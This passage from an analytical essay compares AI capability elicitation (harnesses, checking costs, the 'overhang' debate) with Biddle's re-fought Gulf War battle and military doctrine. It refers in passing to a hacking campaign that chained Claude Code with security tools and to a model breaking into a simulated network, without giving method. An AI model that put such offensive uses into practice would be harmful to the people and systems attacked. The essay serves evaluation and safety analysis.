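so AI saves time only if c is less than pT. Suppose p is 40% and c is 40 minutes. A newcomer to a project who needs 240 minutes alone would average 184 minutes with AI, a saving of 23%. An expert who needs only 60 minutes would average 76, or 27% more. In practice, newcomers may check more slowly, and even a rejected answer can contain useful ideas. But the example shows how one model, with the same success rate for both, can help one person and slow down another.

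Checking was easier for the hackers in the espionage campaign, who could test a password by trying it. They also needed only a few successes among 30 targets, whereas the maintainers of a large program need nearly every change to be correct and may not discover a mistake for months. The same test score can therefore be too low for the maintainers but good enough for the hackers.

Checking can also delay work at later stages. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that hadn't yet. AI agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. Reviewers took longer over each change, wrote more comments and asked for more revisions.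 MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar finding, that developers with AI write much more code without a matching increase in the new software they release.

For example, suppose a new feature takes four days to write, two to review and four for everything else. If AI halves the writing time but adds a day of review, the feature takes nine days instead of ten. A test of coding alone would show a 50% reduction in writing time, but the customer would get the feature 10% sooner.

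Judging work by a client's standards also lowers scores. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The newer models had better harnesses, so the increase can't be credited to the models alone. Epoch AI's Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two lead its general index of AI capabilities.

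### Is there an overhang?

In debates about AI safety, an *overhang* is the difference between what existing models could do and what people get from them. Those who think it is large point out that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after OpenAI released it in 2020. Developers now put far more effort into building the next model than into exploring the current one, so they may replace each model before anyone has found its best uses.

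If this is right, rules that take effect when a model passes a certain test could come too late, because the model might already be able to do much more than the test showed. A pause in training would not stop progress, since people would keep finding better ways to use the models they had. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model after someone discovers a dangerous use.

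The espionage campaign fits this argument. Claude Code and the security tools were already available, and the group's main advance was to connect them. Similarly, better harnesses multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights.

Skeptics reply that developers now do much of this exploring themselves, through reinforcement learning on long tasks. The small differences between good coding harnesses support this view. They also argue that many failures come from real limits in the model, such as trouble understanding complicated, unfamiliar code. A detailed, task-specific prompt may fix such a failure, but some of the ability then comes from the person who wrote it. Skeptics accept that much larger computing budgets would improve results, but expect them to be too expensive to be practical. That objection is weak at least for hacking exercises, because the larger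 budget that revealed new abilities in AISI's tests cost only about $10 per run.

One test of the argument is whether an older model, used as well as possible, can match a newer one, and the result depends on the task. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 in NVIDIA's NOOA harness beat the newer Sol with OpenAI's two settings. But in the coding results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its best harness scored well below later Claude models in their worst harnesses.

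METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so extra human effort can make up for some of the difference between models. The experiment doesn't show whether the Opus 4.6 users could eventually have matched what the Fable 5 users achieved in eight hours.

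More use doesn't always bring out more ability. In the laboratory trial, people in the AI group who uploaded more pictures for a model to examine, or who used the models more in general, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Forty percent of the group never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues think better training in how to use the models might have helped, since everyone had only four hours of it.

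Skeptics have proposed estimating the largest plausible overhang by assuming that, with enough effort, a model could do as well on other kinds of work as it does on tasks that developers train for heavily, such as coding. This is a sensible starting point for known tasks, but it can't cover uses nobody has thought of. It also concerns what the most skilled users could achieve, while the attacks the NCSC described depended on how quickly other people could copy them. Once someone had packaged the necessary skill in a free or cheap harness, attackers who could never have built one could do more with the same models.

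## What did re-fighting a Gulf War battle by computer show about weapons and skill?

Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts inside and outside the US government predicted how many soldiers the American-led Coalition would lose in driving the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and the next best by a factor of six. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) argues that forecasts go wrong when they look mainly at the number and technical quality of each side's weapons, which is a component test of the two armies.

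Wrong troop counts may explain part of the error. During the war, the US command estimated that Iraq had 547,000 troops in the area. A later survey commissioned by the US Air Force put the number at 200,000 to 220,000 just before the ground attack. But by Biddle's lowest estimate, 1,200 Iraqi armored vehicles survived the bombing and fought back. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, the Iraqis would have destroyed 160 Coalition vehicles, but they destroyed about 40.

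Most explanations of the war's outcome credited either the Coalition's technology or Iraq's weakness. John Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), for example, described the Iraqis as fairly well armed but confused and terrified. Biddle instead proposed an interaction effect, in which new weapons let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before. Researchers can repeat a simulated battle with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real war. Testers made a similar comparison when they ran one AI model in two harnesses.

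Four analysts disputed Biddle's account in the journal *International Security* in 1997, and he answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997).

### The Battle of 73 Easting

On February 26, 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were driving east across the Iraqi desert in a sandstorm. Together they had 28 M1A1 tanks and 37 lightly armored Bradley fighting vehicles. Near a map line called 73 Easting, they met a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The Iraqis had 91 tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, about 1.4 times the American total, although *73 Easting* (Orlansky and Thorpe, 1992), the record of a conference on the battle, describes the Americans as outnumbered three to one.

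One American troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys, destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles. The Americans lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire and another to friendly fire. The Iraqis fought back, firing on the American vehicles from close range and counterattacking after dark.

Keaney (1997), in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*, objected that the battle was not typical because few other Iraqi units had massed for a defense like this one. Biddle replied that it was fought along one part of a defensive line more than 80 kilometers long, with at least 1,200 armored vehicles, and that the other battles along the line had similar results. At Medina Ridge, for instance, an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi one of about the same size without losing a soldier. The battle is therefore a reasonable example of the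 fighting against the Republican Guard, though not of the war as a whole, because Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers.

### Turning the battle into an experiment

Researchers recorded the battle in unusual detail. They surveyed the battlefield, interviewed American participants and studied radio records. They then showed the participants an animated reconstruction and asked them to help resolve contradictions.

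Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, entered this information into Janus, a US Army combat simulation that represents each tank separately. The American vehicles follow their recorded routes. Janus calculates which vehicles can see one another, then uses probabilities and random draws to determine whether each shot hits and destroys its target.

Biddle used Janus to vary two American technologies, two Iraqi errors and one aspect of American skill:

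- **Thermal sights** form an image from heat. In the storm, American crews could see 1,500 meters or more with them, while ordinary sights reached 400 to 600 meters at best.
- **Air supremacy** mattered here in an indirect way. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews stayed in shelters instead of in their vehicles, which they knew were the main targets.
- **Poor positions** were an Iraqi error. The Iraqis parked on the surface behind piles of sand, which gave away their locations but could not stop a tank round. Western crews dig a ramp. They wait at the deep end with only the commander's hatch above ground, and drive up to fire when they see a target.
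- **Missing warning** was another Iraqi error. The Iraqi outposts did not report the American approach, and no commander treated their silence as a sign of attack. Some crews took the first explosions for an air raid and ran for shelter.
- **A compact formation** let the American vehicles arrive and fire together. In one run, Biddle replaced it with nine small groups spaced three kilometers apart.

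The table gives the average American losses, out of 68 armored vehicles.

| Run | US technology | Iraqi errors left in | US formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Both | Compact | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Compact | almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Missing warning | Compact | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | Compact | about 2 |
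| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | Compact | 39 |
| E | Air supremacy only | Both | Compact | 16 |
| F | Neither | Both | Compact | 40 |
| G | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Both | Strung out | more than 25 |

In the base case, the Americans can see the Iraqi positions long before the Iraqis can see them, and many Iraqi vehicles are not ready to fire. In run A, the Iraqis have been warned and are waiting below ground level, where thermal sights cannot detect them. Their tanks come up to fire only when the Americans are close enough for ordinary sights. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30.

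Correcting only one of the errors barely helps the Iraqis. In run B, their tanks are well hidden but not ready, and the Americans destroy them at close range. In run C, the crews are ready, but the Americans destroy their exposed vehicles from beyond the range of Iraqi sights.

Without thermal sights, the Americans have to come within the Iraqis' view before they can shoot. In run D, the Iraqi crews are ready for them, and the Americans lose 39 vehicles. In run E, the attack is a surprise, so fewer Iraqis fire back in the first minutes and the Americans lose 16. Run F keeps the surprise but also removes American air supremacy, so bombing has not driven the Iraqis out of their vehicles. The Americans lose 40, close to the loss in run D, probably because the Iraqi crews can fight from the start in both runs.

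In run G, the Americans have every technical advantage and the Iraqis make both errors. But each small group of Americans is too weak to destroy all the Iraqi vehicles before the Iraqis can see it, and the surviving vehicles fire back.

### Why the effects do not add up

The effect of correcting either Iraqi error depends on the rest of the situation. When the Iraqis dig in properly but still get no warning, the Americans lose three more vehicles. When the Iraqis get a warning but are still badly dug in, American losses barely change. Adding the effects from runs B and C would therefore predict about three more American vehicles lost in run A, where both errors are corrected, but the increase is almost 48.

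| Change | Extra US losses in one situation | Extra US losses in another |
|---|---|---|
| The Iraqis dig in properly | 3, without a warning | almost 48, with a warning |
| The Iraqis get a warning | about 0, if the Americans have thermal sights | 23, if they don't |
| The Americans lose their thermal sights | 14, if the Iraqis get no warning | about 37, if they do |

The Americans have thermal sights throughout the first row, and the Iraqis have poor positions throughout the other two. The Americans can use their technology to win with few losses in two ways, by shooting from out of sight or by catching the Iraqi crews unready. Preventing one does the Iraqis little good if the other still works.

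In the simulations, technology mattered about as much as the Iraqi errors. Taking away thermal sights and air supremacy raised American losses from 2 vehicles to 40, while correcting both Iraqi errors raised them to almost 50. The study supports an interaction between skill and technology, but it does not show that skill alone decides a battle.

The comparison also depends on what Biddle chose to vary. He removed two of the Coalition's many technical advantages and corrected two of the Iraqis' many errors. A different choice could have made either total larger.

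### Did bombing cause the Iraqi errors?

The experiment treats Iraqi skill and American air power as separate factors. If bombing caused the Iraqis' errors, air power produced some of the effect that Biddle attributes to poor skill. According to Biddle, Keaney made this argument, as did Mahnken and Watts (1997) in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future*.

Biddle replied that the Iraqis had fought hardly any better in their war with Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat. He also asked how bombing could have kept engineers from knowing how to dig a tank position. The blocking force had moved into place after the ground war began, so air attacks had not stopped it from moving.

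This reply is convincing about the positions. It is weaker about the missing warning, because Biddle himself notes that bombing destroyed command posts and communications. He also accepts that air attacks made the Iraqis' existing weaknesses worse.

### Evidence from outside the simulation

Real forces provide two rough comparisons, one with older weapons and one with a better opponent.

Most US Marine tanks in the war were M60A1s, a 1960s design, and few had thermal sights. Yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their tanks, even though they faced Iraqi armored divisions that fought back. This is evidence that the newest tanks don't explain the low losses. But the Marines also benefited from air supremacy, and the Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armored vehicles destroyed on its front were empty. The Marines are therefore not an example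 of skill without advanced technology.

The simulated case closest to the Marines' battle is run E, with air supremacy, no thermal sights and both Iraqi errors. The Americans lost 16 of their 68 vehicles in that run, nearly a quarter, which is much worse than the Marines did. The conditions were different, but the gap may also exist because Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the user adds an error. Beyond those two errors, the real Iraqis shot badly, maintained their vehicles poorly and seldom coordinated with their artillery.

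The other comparison comes from the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert. There, US Army units with M1A1 tanks fight mock battles against a highly skilled opposing force whose vehicles stand in for Soviet-designed T-72s, the Republican Guard's main tank. Biddle reports that in hundreds of battles, the side with the simulated T-72s has almost always won. He cites an article by John Nagl about a tank unit that won in Iraq and then lost badly at the center.

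So having the better tank does not guarantee victory, let alone low losses. But a force that fights so often in the same desert presumably also knows the ground better than visiting forces do, which would help it even if the two sides were equally skilled.

### Could either advantage have been enough?

Daryl Press, another of the 1997 critics, offered a different explanation. As Biddle summarizes it, the Coalition had more advantages than it needed, and either its skill or its technology alone would have been enough.

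As evidence about skill, Press cited the battle at Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines defeated an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, while most Coalition ground combat in the war consisted of attacks on prepared positions. Press noted that the Marines had also counterattacked, but they did so against Iraqis who were moving or assembling in the open. Burqan is therefore weak evidence of how the Americans at 73 Easting would have fared with older equipment.

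To argue for the importance of technology, Press pointed to Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at M1A1s from close range and did little damage. He took this as evidence that even skilled defenders could not have stopped such a tank. But Biddle calculates that at least 76 T-72s together scored only 4 to 11 hits, so their crews were not very skilled. The Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armor on their sides and rear, and a better-trained defender would deliberately try for such shots. This rebuts Press's example, though it doesn't show how many tanks a skilled defender would have destroyed.

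Press and Biddle disagree partly about what needs explaining. Press asked why the war was so one-sided, while Biddle asked why the Coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Israel also won a one-sided victory in 1967, but its loss rate was more than ten times as high. An army can lose 40 vehicles in a battle and still win the war. Press could therefore be right that the Coalition would have won easily with only one of its advantages, even if it needed both to win with so few losses.

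### How far to trust the simulation

Mahnken and Watts objected that Biddle's analysis rested almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulation takes up about eight of the article's 40 pages and that he used it to test a theory he had built from other evidence. His reply is fair for the article as a whole, but only the simulation runs vary one factor while holding the others fixed, so the case for an interaction this large between weapons and skill depends heavily on them.

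Janus came close to the real result. Its base case had two American losses, while Iraqi fire caused one in the battle. Christenson and Zirkle were surprised that they didn't have to adjust the simulation to match the actual losses. Yet their simulated tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125, partly because Christenson and Zirkle had no data on the most powerful American ammunition. They also assumed that every Iraqi vehicle had a crew. A simulation can reach the right total through errors that cancel out, and it may then go wrong when a user changes the conditions.

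Random variation is a smaller problem. Christenson and Zirkle averaged only three runs for each case. If Biddle's averages come from similarly few runs, chance could explain the difference between 2 and 5 losses, but not the difference between 2 and almost 50.

Details of the setup matter more. When the Army ran its own version with better Iraqi positions, the Americans suffered far less than in Biddle's run A. The Army left the Iraqi tanks' turrets above ground throughout, whereas Biddle kept the tanks fully hidden until their crews saw a target. Biddle regards the Army's version as a partial correction of the Iraqi positioning error, which fits his theory. The difference between the two versions also means his most striking result depends on every simulated crew using the ramp correctly.

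In Christenson and Zirkle's other experiments, technology mattered more. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every one the Iraqis lost. When they also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face west, toward the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. Facing west had made little difference when only the Americans had thermal sights, so this is another interaction effect. In clear weather, with the original sights, losses were nearly equal. So the advantage of thermal sights depended on the storm as well as on Iraqi mistakes, although in clear weather the real Americans would also have had air support.

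These results seem to conflict with Biddle's suspicion, in his reply to his critics, that Iraqis with American equipment and their actual level of skill would have done about as badly as they did. The simulation can't settle whether he was right, because it gave the new sights to Iraqi crews who shot as well as Americans.

### What the runs leave open

Biddle's simulation runs suggest that better weapons make soldiers' skill more important, contrary to the common belief among military theorists that Dupuy (1997) described in *Technology and the Human Factor in War*. Against attackers without thermal sights or air supremacy, the Iraqis could make both errors and still destroy 40 vehicles, but against attackers with both technologies, even one error was disastrous. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little when both sides are skilled.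 He saw this as a first step toward a wider theory of warfare.

The runs support the claim about unskilled armies much better than the claim about skilled ones. To test the claim about skilled armies, Biddle would have needed to compare run A with a battle in which the Iraqis made neither error and the Americans had neither technology, but the article reports no such run. American losses could have risen by only about 18 vehicles in that battle, because the force had just 68 and lost almost 50 of them in run A. Iraqi losses might have shown a larger effect.

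Many people drew a different lesson from the war. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the war inspired an enthusiasm for new technology that influenced American policymakers for decades. In 2018, The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* still called the role of skill a neglected lesson.

Biddle warned against cutting training to pay for new weapons, and argued that a loss of skill is more dangerous than a lack of advanced technology. His runs support the warning, since the Americans lost more than 23 extra vehicles when their advance was badly organized, even with all their equipment. The runs don't support the comparison, because the Americans lost 38 extra vehicles without either technology, and no run shows how many they would have lost if their skill had declined more broadly.

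## Does military history show that doctrine decides, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting did not test his boldest claim, that better weapons change little when both armies are skilled. He returned to it in *Military Power* (2004), which extends the argument from one battle in 1991 to land warfare since 1900. There is good historical evidence that tactics change what weapons can do, but much weaker evidence that tactics matter more than weapons. Only part of the lesson applies to AI.

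### The modern system

Biddle's *Introduction* to the book starts with the artillery and machine guns that, by 1914, had made it suicidal for masses of soldiers to advance in the open. Later weapons have mostly increased the distance at which exposure can be fatal. An army that wants to take or hold ground therefore has to reduce its exposure. Biddle calls the methods that armies had developed for this by 1918 the *modern system*.

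In a small fight, soldiers use cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which keeps the enemy from seeing them. They spread out so that one shell cannot hit many of them. Some fire mainly to stop the enemy from shooting back, which is called *suppression*, while small groups advance under their own leaders. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together because each can protect the others from some threats. Over a campaign, defenders arrange positions many kilometers deep and keep reserves to send wherever the attack comes. Attackers thin out quiet sectors to gather a large force at one point.

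A weapon's value depends on how much of the opposing army is exposed to it. Suppose a weapon destroys 30% of exposed targets. An army with 80% of its force exposed loses 24%, and an army with 5% exposed loses 1.5%. If a better weapon destroys 90% of exposed targets, the first army loses 72% and the second 4.5%. Losses triple in both cases, but the first army has probably collapsed, while the second can keep fighting.

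Biddle argues that this is why better weapons widen the gap between armies that can use the modern system and those that can't. He argues similarly that a larger army wins by its size only if enough of it survives to reach the enemy, so superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant.

Many armies know about these methods and still don't use them. Course notes on *Military Power* list some of the obstacles Biddle identifies. A deep defense means giving up territory at first, which is politically painful. Junior officers have to make their own decisions, and an authoritarian government may not want officers who do. Conscripts who serve briefly may leave before they have learned enough.

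Biddle's theory covers only fairly intense land warfare between forces trying to control territory. Within that scope, he judges military power by the losses on each side, the ground gained and the time taken, rather than by a single number, and he points out that different governments would weigh these differently. An army that is good at defending its own country may be bad at invading another or at keeping the peace.

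### Two battles that should have gone the other way

Biddle chose two of his historical cases because theories based on equipment and numbers seem to predict the wrong result. One was Operation Michael, the German attack on the British in northern France in March 1918. The Germans had few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and three years of trench warfare suggested that the defense would hold. But the Germans broke through the shallow British positions and advanced about 60 kilometers in two weeks, although they failed to turn this into a decisive victory.

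Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, was the reverse. The British attacked the Germans in Normandy with far more tanks, men and aircraft. According to HistoryNet, more than 4,500 Allied aircraft took part on the first day, and some 7,700 tons of bombs were dropped, nearly half of them in less than 45 minutes. The German defense was deep and well hidden, with large reserves behind it. The British tanks advanced on a narrow front without enough help from infantry and artillery. The British lost several hundred tanks and gained about ten kilometers.

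The outcomes of Michael and Goodwood were the reverse of what equipment and numbers would predict, but doctrine was not the only possible reason. Thick fog hid the German infantry on the first morning of Michael, providing some of the concealment that Biddle's theory attributes to skill. At Goodwood, many German tanks and antitank guns could destroy a British tank from far away. Biddle considers both the fog and the quality of German tanks and rejects them as full explanations. However, the side that did unexpectedly well was German in both battles and its opponent was British, so any other advantage the German army had over the British would produce the same pattern.

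Biddle's third case, the Gulf War, adds a different pair of armies, and his explanation is the same as in his simulations.

### What the statistics can show

*Transformation* (Owens, 2006), a review of Biddle's book, retells a story about the Vietnam War. In 1969, Pentagon analysts fed all the figures they had on the United States and North Vietnam into a computer and asked when America would win. The output was "You won in 1964." The story may not be true, but Biddle reports that standard measures of military strength, such as population, military spending and the number of troops, predict who wins about as well as a coin flip.

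This is strong evidence against relying on such measures, but weaker evidence for the modern system, because something else could explain the results they miss. Biddle couldn't test his theory directly, because he would have needed a record of the tactics each side used in hundreds of battles, and the standard databases don't contain one. He tested its predictions indirectly instead. For example, if deadlier weapons do heavy damage to unskilled armies but little to skilled ones, the results of battles should become more varied over time. The course notes report that most of his tests supported the theory at least partly, while most of the predictions he drew from rival theories failed.

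The data were also narrow. The main battle database had 381 battles from only 18 of the 46 wars between states in the twentieth century, and the United States, Germany or Israel took part in 85% of them. Patterns in this database may therefore reflect three unusual armies more than war in general.

Earlier researchers had noticed that democracies tend to win their wars. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long measured how many enemy soldiers an army killed or wounded for each of its own losses, and found that education and skills, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western culture explained much of the democratic advantage. They suspect that these traits also shape how armies fight. If so, a government can't choose the doctrine its army actually follows the way it chooses a tank, because that doctrine depends on the society the soldiers come from.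 But "Western culture" is vague and could stand for many things the researchers didn't measure.

Grauer and Horowitz (2012), in *What Determines Military Victory?*, tested the modern system more directly by comparing how armies fought in decisive battles with which side won, and found support for Biddle. Their method has two weaknesses. Researchers usually know how a war ended when they decide which of its battles were decisive, so they may choose battles that fit a tidy story. Recording only which side won also doesn't show how well each army fought. The Soviet Union's war against Finland in 1940 and the United States' Gulf War both count as victories, but the Soviet Union lost more than five soldiers for every Finnish loss, while the United States had fewer than 0.03 losses for every Iraqi one.

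### Does doctrine decide?

Reviewers admired the book but did not agree on how strong its claim is. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called it a major contribution to the analysis of military power. According to Princeton University Press's page for the book, *Military Power*, new technology has opposite effects depending on how armies use their forces. Kugler's review, *Military Power* (2005), describes a milder theory, in which how armies use their forces matters as much as the forces' size and technology.

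Kugler's version fits the evidence better. Owens points out that most military historians consider the German army of both world wars more skilled in battle than its opponents, yet Germany lost both. Its enemies had much more equipment, and its leaders made bad strategic choices. These defeats refute the slogan that the better doctrine wins, but they don't refute Biddle, who explains the results of battles and campaigns and accepts that wars depend on more than military power.

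Skill is also hard to predict, even when analysts know it matters. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that, by Biddle's own account, forecasts based on how armies fight have a poor record too. An analyst can count tanks from a satellite photograph, but has to guess how well their crews will work together under fire. In early 2022, many Western analysts expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, partly because they overestimated its army's training and organization. Analysts can judge doctrine much more easily after a battle, but if they infer skill from the result, their theory will fit any outcome.

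### France in 1940

Germany's defeat of France is the most famous example of an army with fewer weapons beating one with more. The figures for tanks and guns come from the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser.

| | Germany | France and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 2,439 | 4,204, of which 3,254 were French |
| Artillery guns | 7,378 | about 14,000 |
| Frontal armor | about 30 mm on the Panzer III and IV, the main German-built medium tanks | 60 mm on the Char B1 bis, the main French heavy tank |
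| Radios | in almost all tanks | missing from most French tanks |
| Turret crew | three in the Panzer III and IV | one in most French tanks |

About 60% of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, light vehicles armed only with machine guns or a 20 mm gun. The best French tanks were formidable one on one. On May 16, a single Char B1 drove into the village of Stonne, destroyed 13 German tanks and drove out again. It had taken about 140 hits, and none had gone through its armor.

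The Germans put their tanks into ten armored divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery, engineers and radio network. Seven of these divisions went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest the French had defended lightly. On May 13, German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan in rubber boats while hundreds of aircraft bombed the French guns. Engineers then built a bridge for the tanks, which reached the English Channel a week later and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France had armored divisions too, but some were only months old, and the army had assigned a large share of its tanks to small units that supported the infantry.

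The last two rows of the table, radios and turrets with room for three men, are differences in equipment, so this was not simply a victory of doctrine over equipment. In a French tank, the commander usually had to load and aim the gun while looking for the enemy and directing the driver. The Germans had better equipment for working together, an advantage that a count of tanks and guns would miss. The case shows that armies can count the wrong equipment, which is a different mistake from ignoring doctrine.

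Frieser also rejects the popular idea that Germany was carrying out a prepared doctrine of *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war. Most German planners had expected a long war of attrition. Germany first planned to send its main attack through central Belgium, but changed the plan after an officer carrying parts of it crash-landed in Belgium in January 1940. Several generals thought the new plan reckless. Once across the Meuse, commanders such as Heinz Guderian pushed ahead faster than their superiors wanted, and the success surprised both sides.

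Other historians put more weight on French decisions. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, had sent his strongest mobile reserve toward the Netherlands, so it wasn't available when the Germans broke through at Sedan. French and British leaders also had intelligence that pointed to an attack through the Ardennes. Ernest May, an American historian, argued in 2000 that France and Britain could well have won if their leaders had taken that possibility seriously.

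These explanations are compatible, since French mistakes created the gap and German organization made it possible to exploit it quickly. But they limit what a single campaign can prove. If the reserve had stayed behind Sedan, the same German doctrine might have failed with heavy losses, and historians might now cite 1940 as proof that armor and artillery matter more than daring.

### New combinations of old machines

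Few of the machines in the German attack were new. Britain had first used tanks in battle in 1916, and all the armies in 1940 had aircraft and radios. In a 1999 study for RAND, an American research organization, Richard Hundley looked at past *revolutions in military affairs*, changes in warfare that made a leading army's or navy's main strengths obsolete or created new ones. He found that these changes usually came from a combination of technologies, and that the successful ones also needed new doctrine and organization. Often the country that first made full use of an invention had not invented it, as with Germany and the tank.

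The same was true of other weapons between the world wars. *Arms and the Man*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes how different countries led in different fields, as the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan developed new doctrines for landing troops from the sea, air defense, armored warfare and aircraft carriers.

Hundley also found that these changes often took decades. Twenty-four years passed between the tank's first battle and the fighting at the Meuse. Some of that time went into improving engines and radios rather than finding the best way to use existing tanks. Peace also slowed that search, because an army that isn't fighting has few ways to test new ideas.

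A history that covers only successful revolutions makes new ideas look better than they are. Hundley thought there had probably been as many failures as successes. Owens lists several forces that changed too quickly or too much, including the British air force between the wars and the French naval reformers of the 1880s, who wanted to replace battleships with small, fast boats. An army that sees a new combination of weapons usually can't tell whether adopting it would be a success or a failure.

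### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has revived the dispute over whether technology can overturn the modern system. According to the course notes, Biddle said his theory would fail if a weapon could reliably find and destroy any target, however well hidden. In 2004 he saw no such weapon coming. Cheap drones with cameras are the best candidate since then, because they can watch a stretch of front all day and attack single soldiers.

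Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets, so a unit had to launch 2.5 to 5 on average for each one that arrived. Jamming stopped some drones, and results varied with the operators' skill.

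Both sides adapted by moving in groups of two or three, digging in under roofs or trees, and keeping vehicles far from the front. Some drones now trail a thin optical cable, which a jammer cannot affect. Biddle had already argued in 2023 that the war looked much like earlier ones. He pointed out that armies in the world wars also lost tanks at very high rates, and that skilled, dug-in defenders stopped attackers then too.

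The responses to drones support him in part, since soldiers are spreading out and hiding more than ever. But the modern system is also supposed to let an attacker gather enough force at one point to break through, and that has become very hard when drones can spot the force assembling. It isn't clear yet whether this difficulty is temporary, as the trench stalemate of 1915 was, or lasting.

The effect of drones also depends on other weapons. Artillery can force soldiers into shelters and keep jamming crews from working, which makes a drone attack more likely to succeed. Drones can in turn help artillery crews aim. A government therefore can't use the 60 to 70% figure to predict how much damage its army would do with drones alone.

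### What carries over to AI

Biddle's book is about armies. The course notes discuss AI only as part of a weapon, specifically whether AI that finds targets would work against an army that hides well. The comparison between a doctrine and a harness is an inference from the two bodies of evidence and doesn't appear in Biddle's book or the notes.

The lesson that carries over best is that one factor's effect can depend on another. At 73 Easting, the value of warning the Iraqi crews depended on whether their tanks were properly dug in. Similarly, the value of extra reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3 depended on whether the harness kept the reasoning. In both cases, someone who varied only one factor could have concluded that it hardly mattered.

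The evidence that performance depends on how a technology is used is better for AI than for military history. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the same model on the same games in two harnesses, and anyone with access to the model and enough money could run a similar comparison. Nobody can rerun Goodwood with better British tactics, and the results of a simulation depend on its assumptions. Military history can suggest where to look for an interaction between model and harness, but it adds little evidence that one exists. It also can't be used to predict the size of the effect, which ranges from tens of points on ARC-AGI-3 to almost nothing between two good coding harnesses.

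The second lesson, that inventories predict outcomes poorly, carries over to AI in a weaker form. A list of a model's scores on separate skills resembles a list of an army's tanks and guns, since both leave out how the parts work together. The example of France in 1940 suggests that the missing item may be as ordinary as a radio. In AI, it may be a setting that keeps a model's earlier reasoning. But AI test scores predict much better than a coin flip. On SWE-bench Verified, a later Claude model scored higher in its worst listed harness than an earlier one did in its best. A buyer who knew only which model was newer would usually have chosen well.

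People also need time to find the best use for a new device. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose about sevenfold once other groups had built better harnesses for the model. As with the tank, someone other than the developer got the most out of it. The delay is far shorter in AI because a team can try an idea in an afternoon, while an army may have to wait for a war to try one.

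### Where the comparison breaks down

The result of a battle depends partly on the opponent's mistakes, as it did on the Iraqis' at 73 Easting. Most AI tasks have no opponent. A bug in a program doesn't adapt to avoid being found, so a harness that finds it today will probably find it tomorrow. An elicitation gap on a coding test is therefore more stable than one army's advantage over another, and easier to measure.

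Cyberattacks are the main exception. The simulated company network that Mythos Preview broke into had no active defenders, whereas real defenders can notice an attack and respond, or leave a password exposed. Biddle's advice that a new weapon can look very effective against a careless opponent but poor against a careful one applies almost unchanged here. An evaluator would need to test the same attacking system against both kinds of defender.

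A second difference is how fast skill spreads. If Biddle and Long are right, good tactics depend on education and on trust between soldiers and their government, which a country can't import along with tanks. A harness is a set of files, so thousands of people can use it the day its designer publishes it.

This makes the military comparison too reassuring in one respect. A defense analyst can assume that a badly trained army will still be badly trained next spring, but someone who judges a model safe because few people know how to use it well can't assume that will last, because a single release could change it for everyone who can afford to run the model. Files don't transfer every skill, however. The novices in the laboratory trial still had to learn to handle cells by hand.

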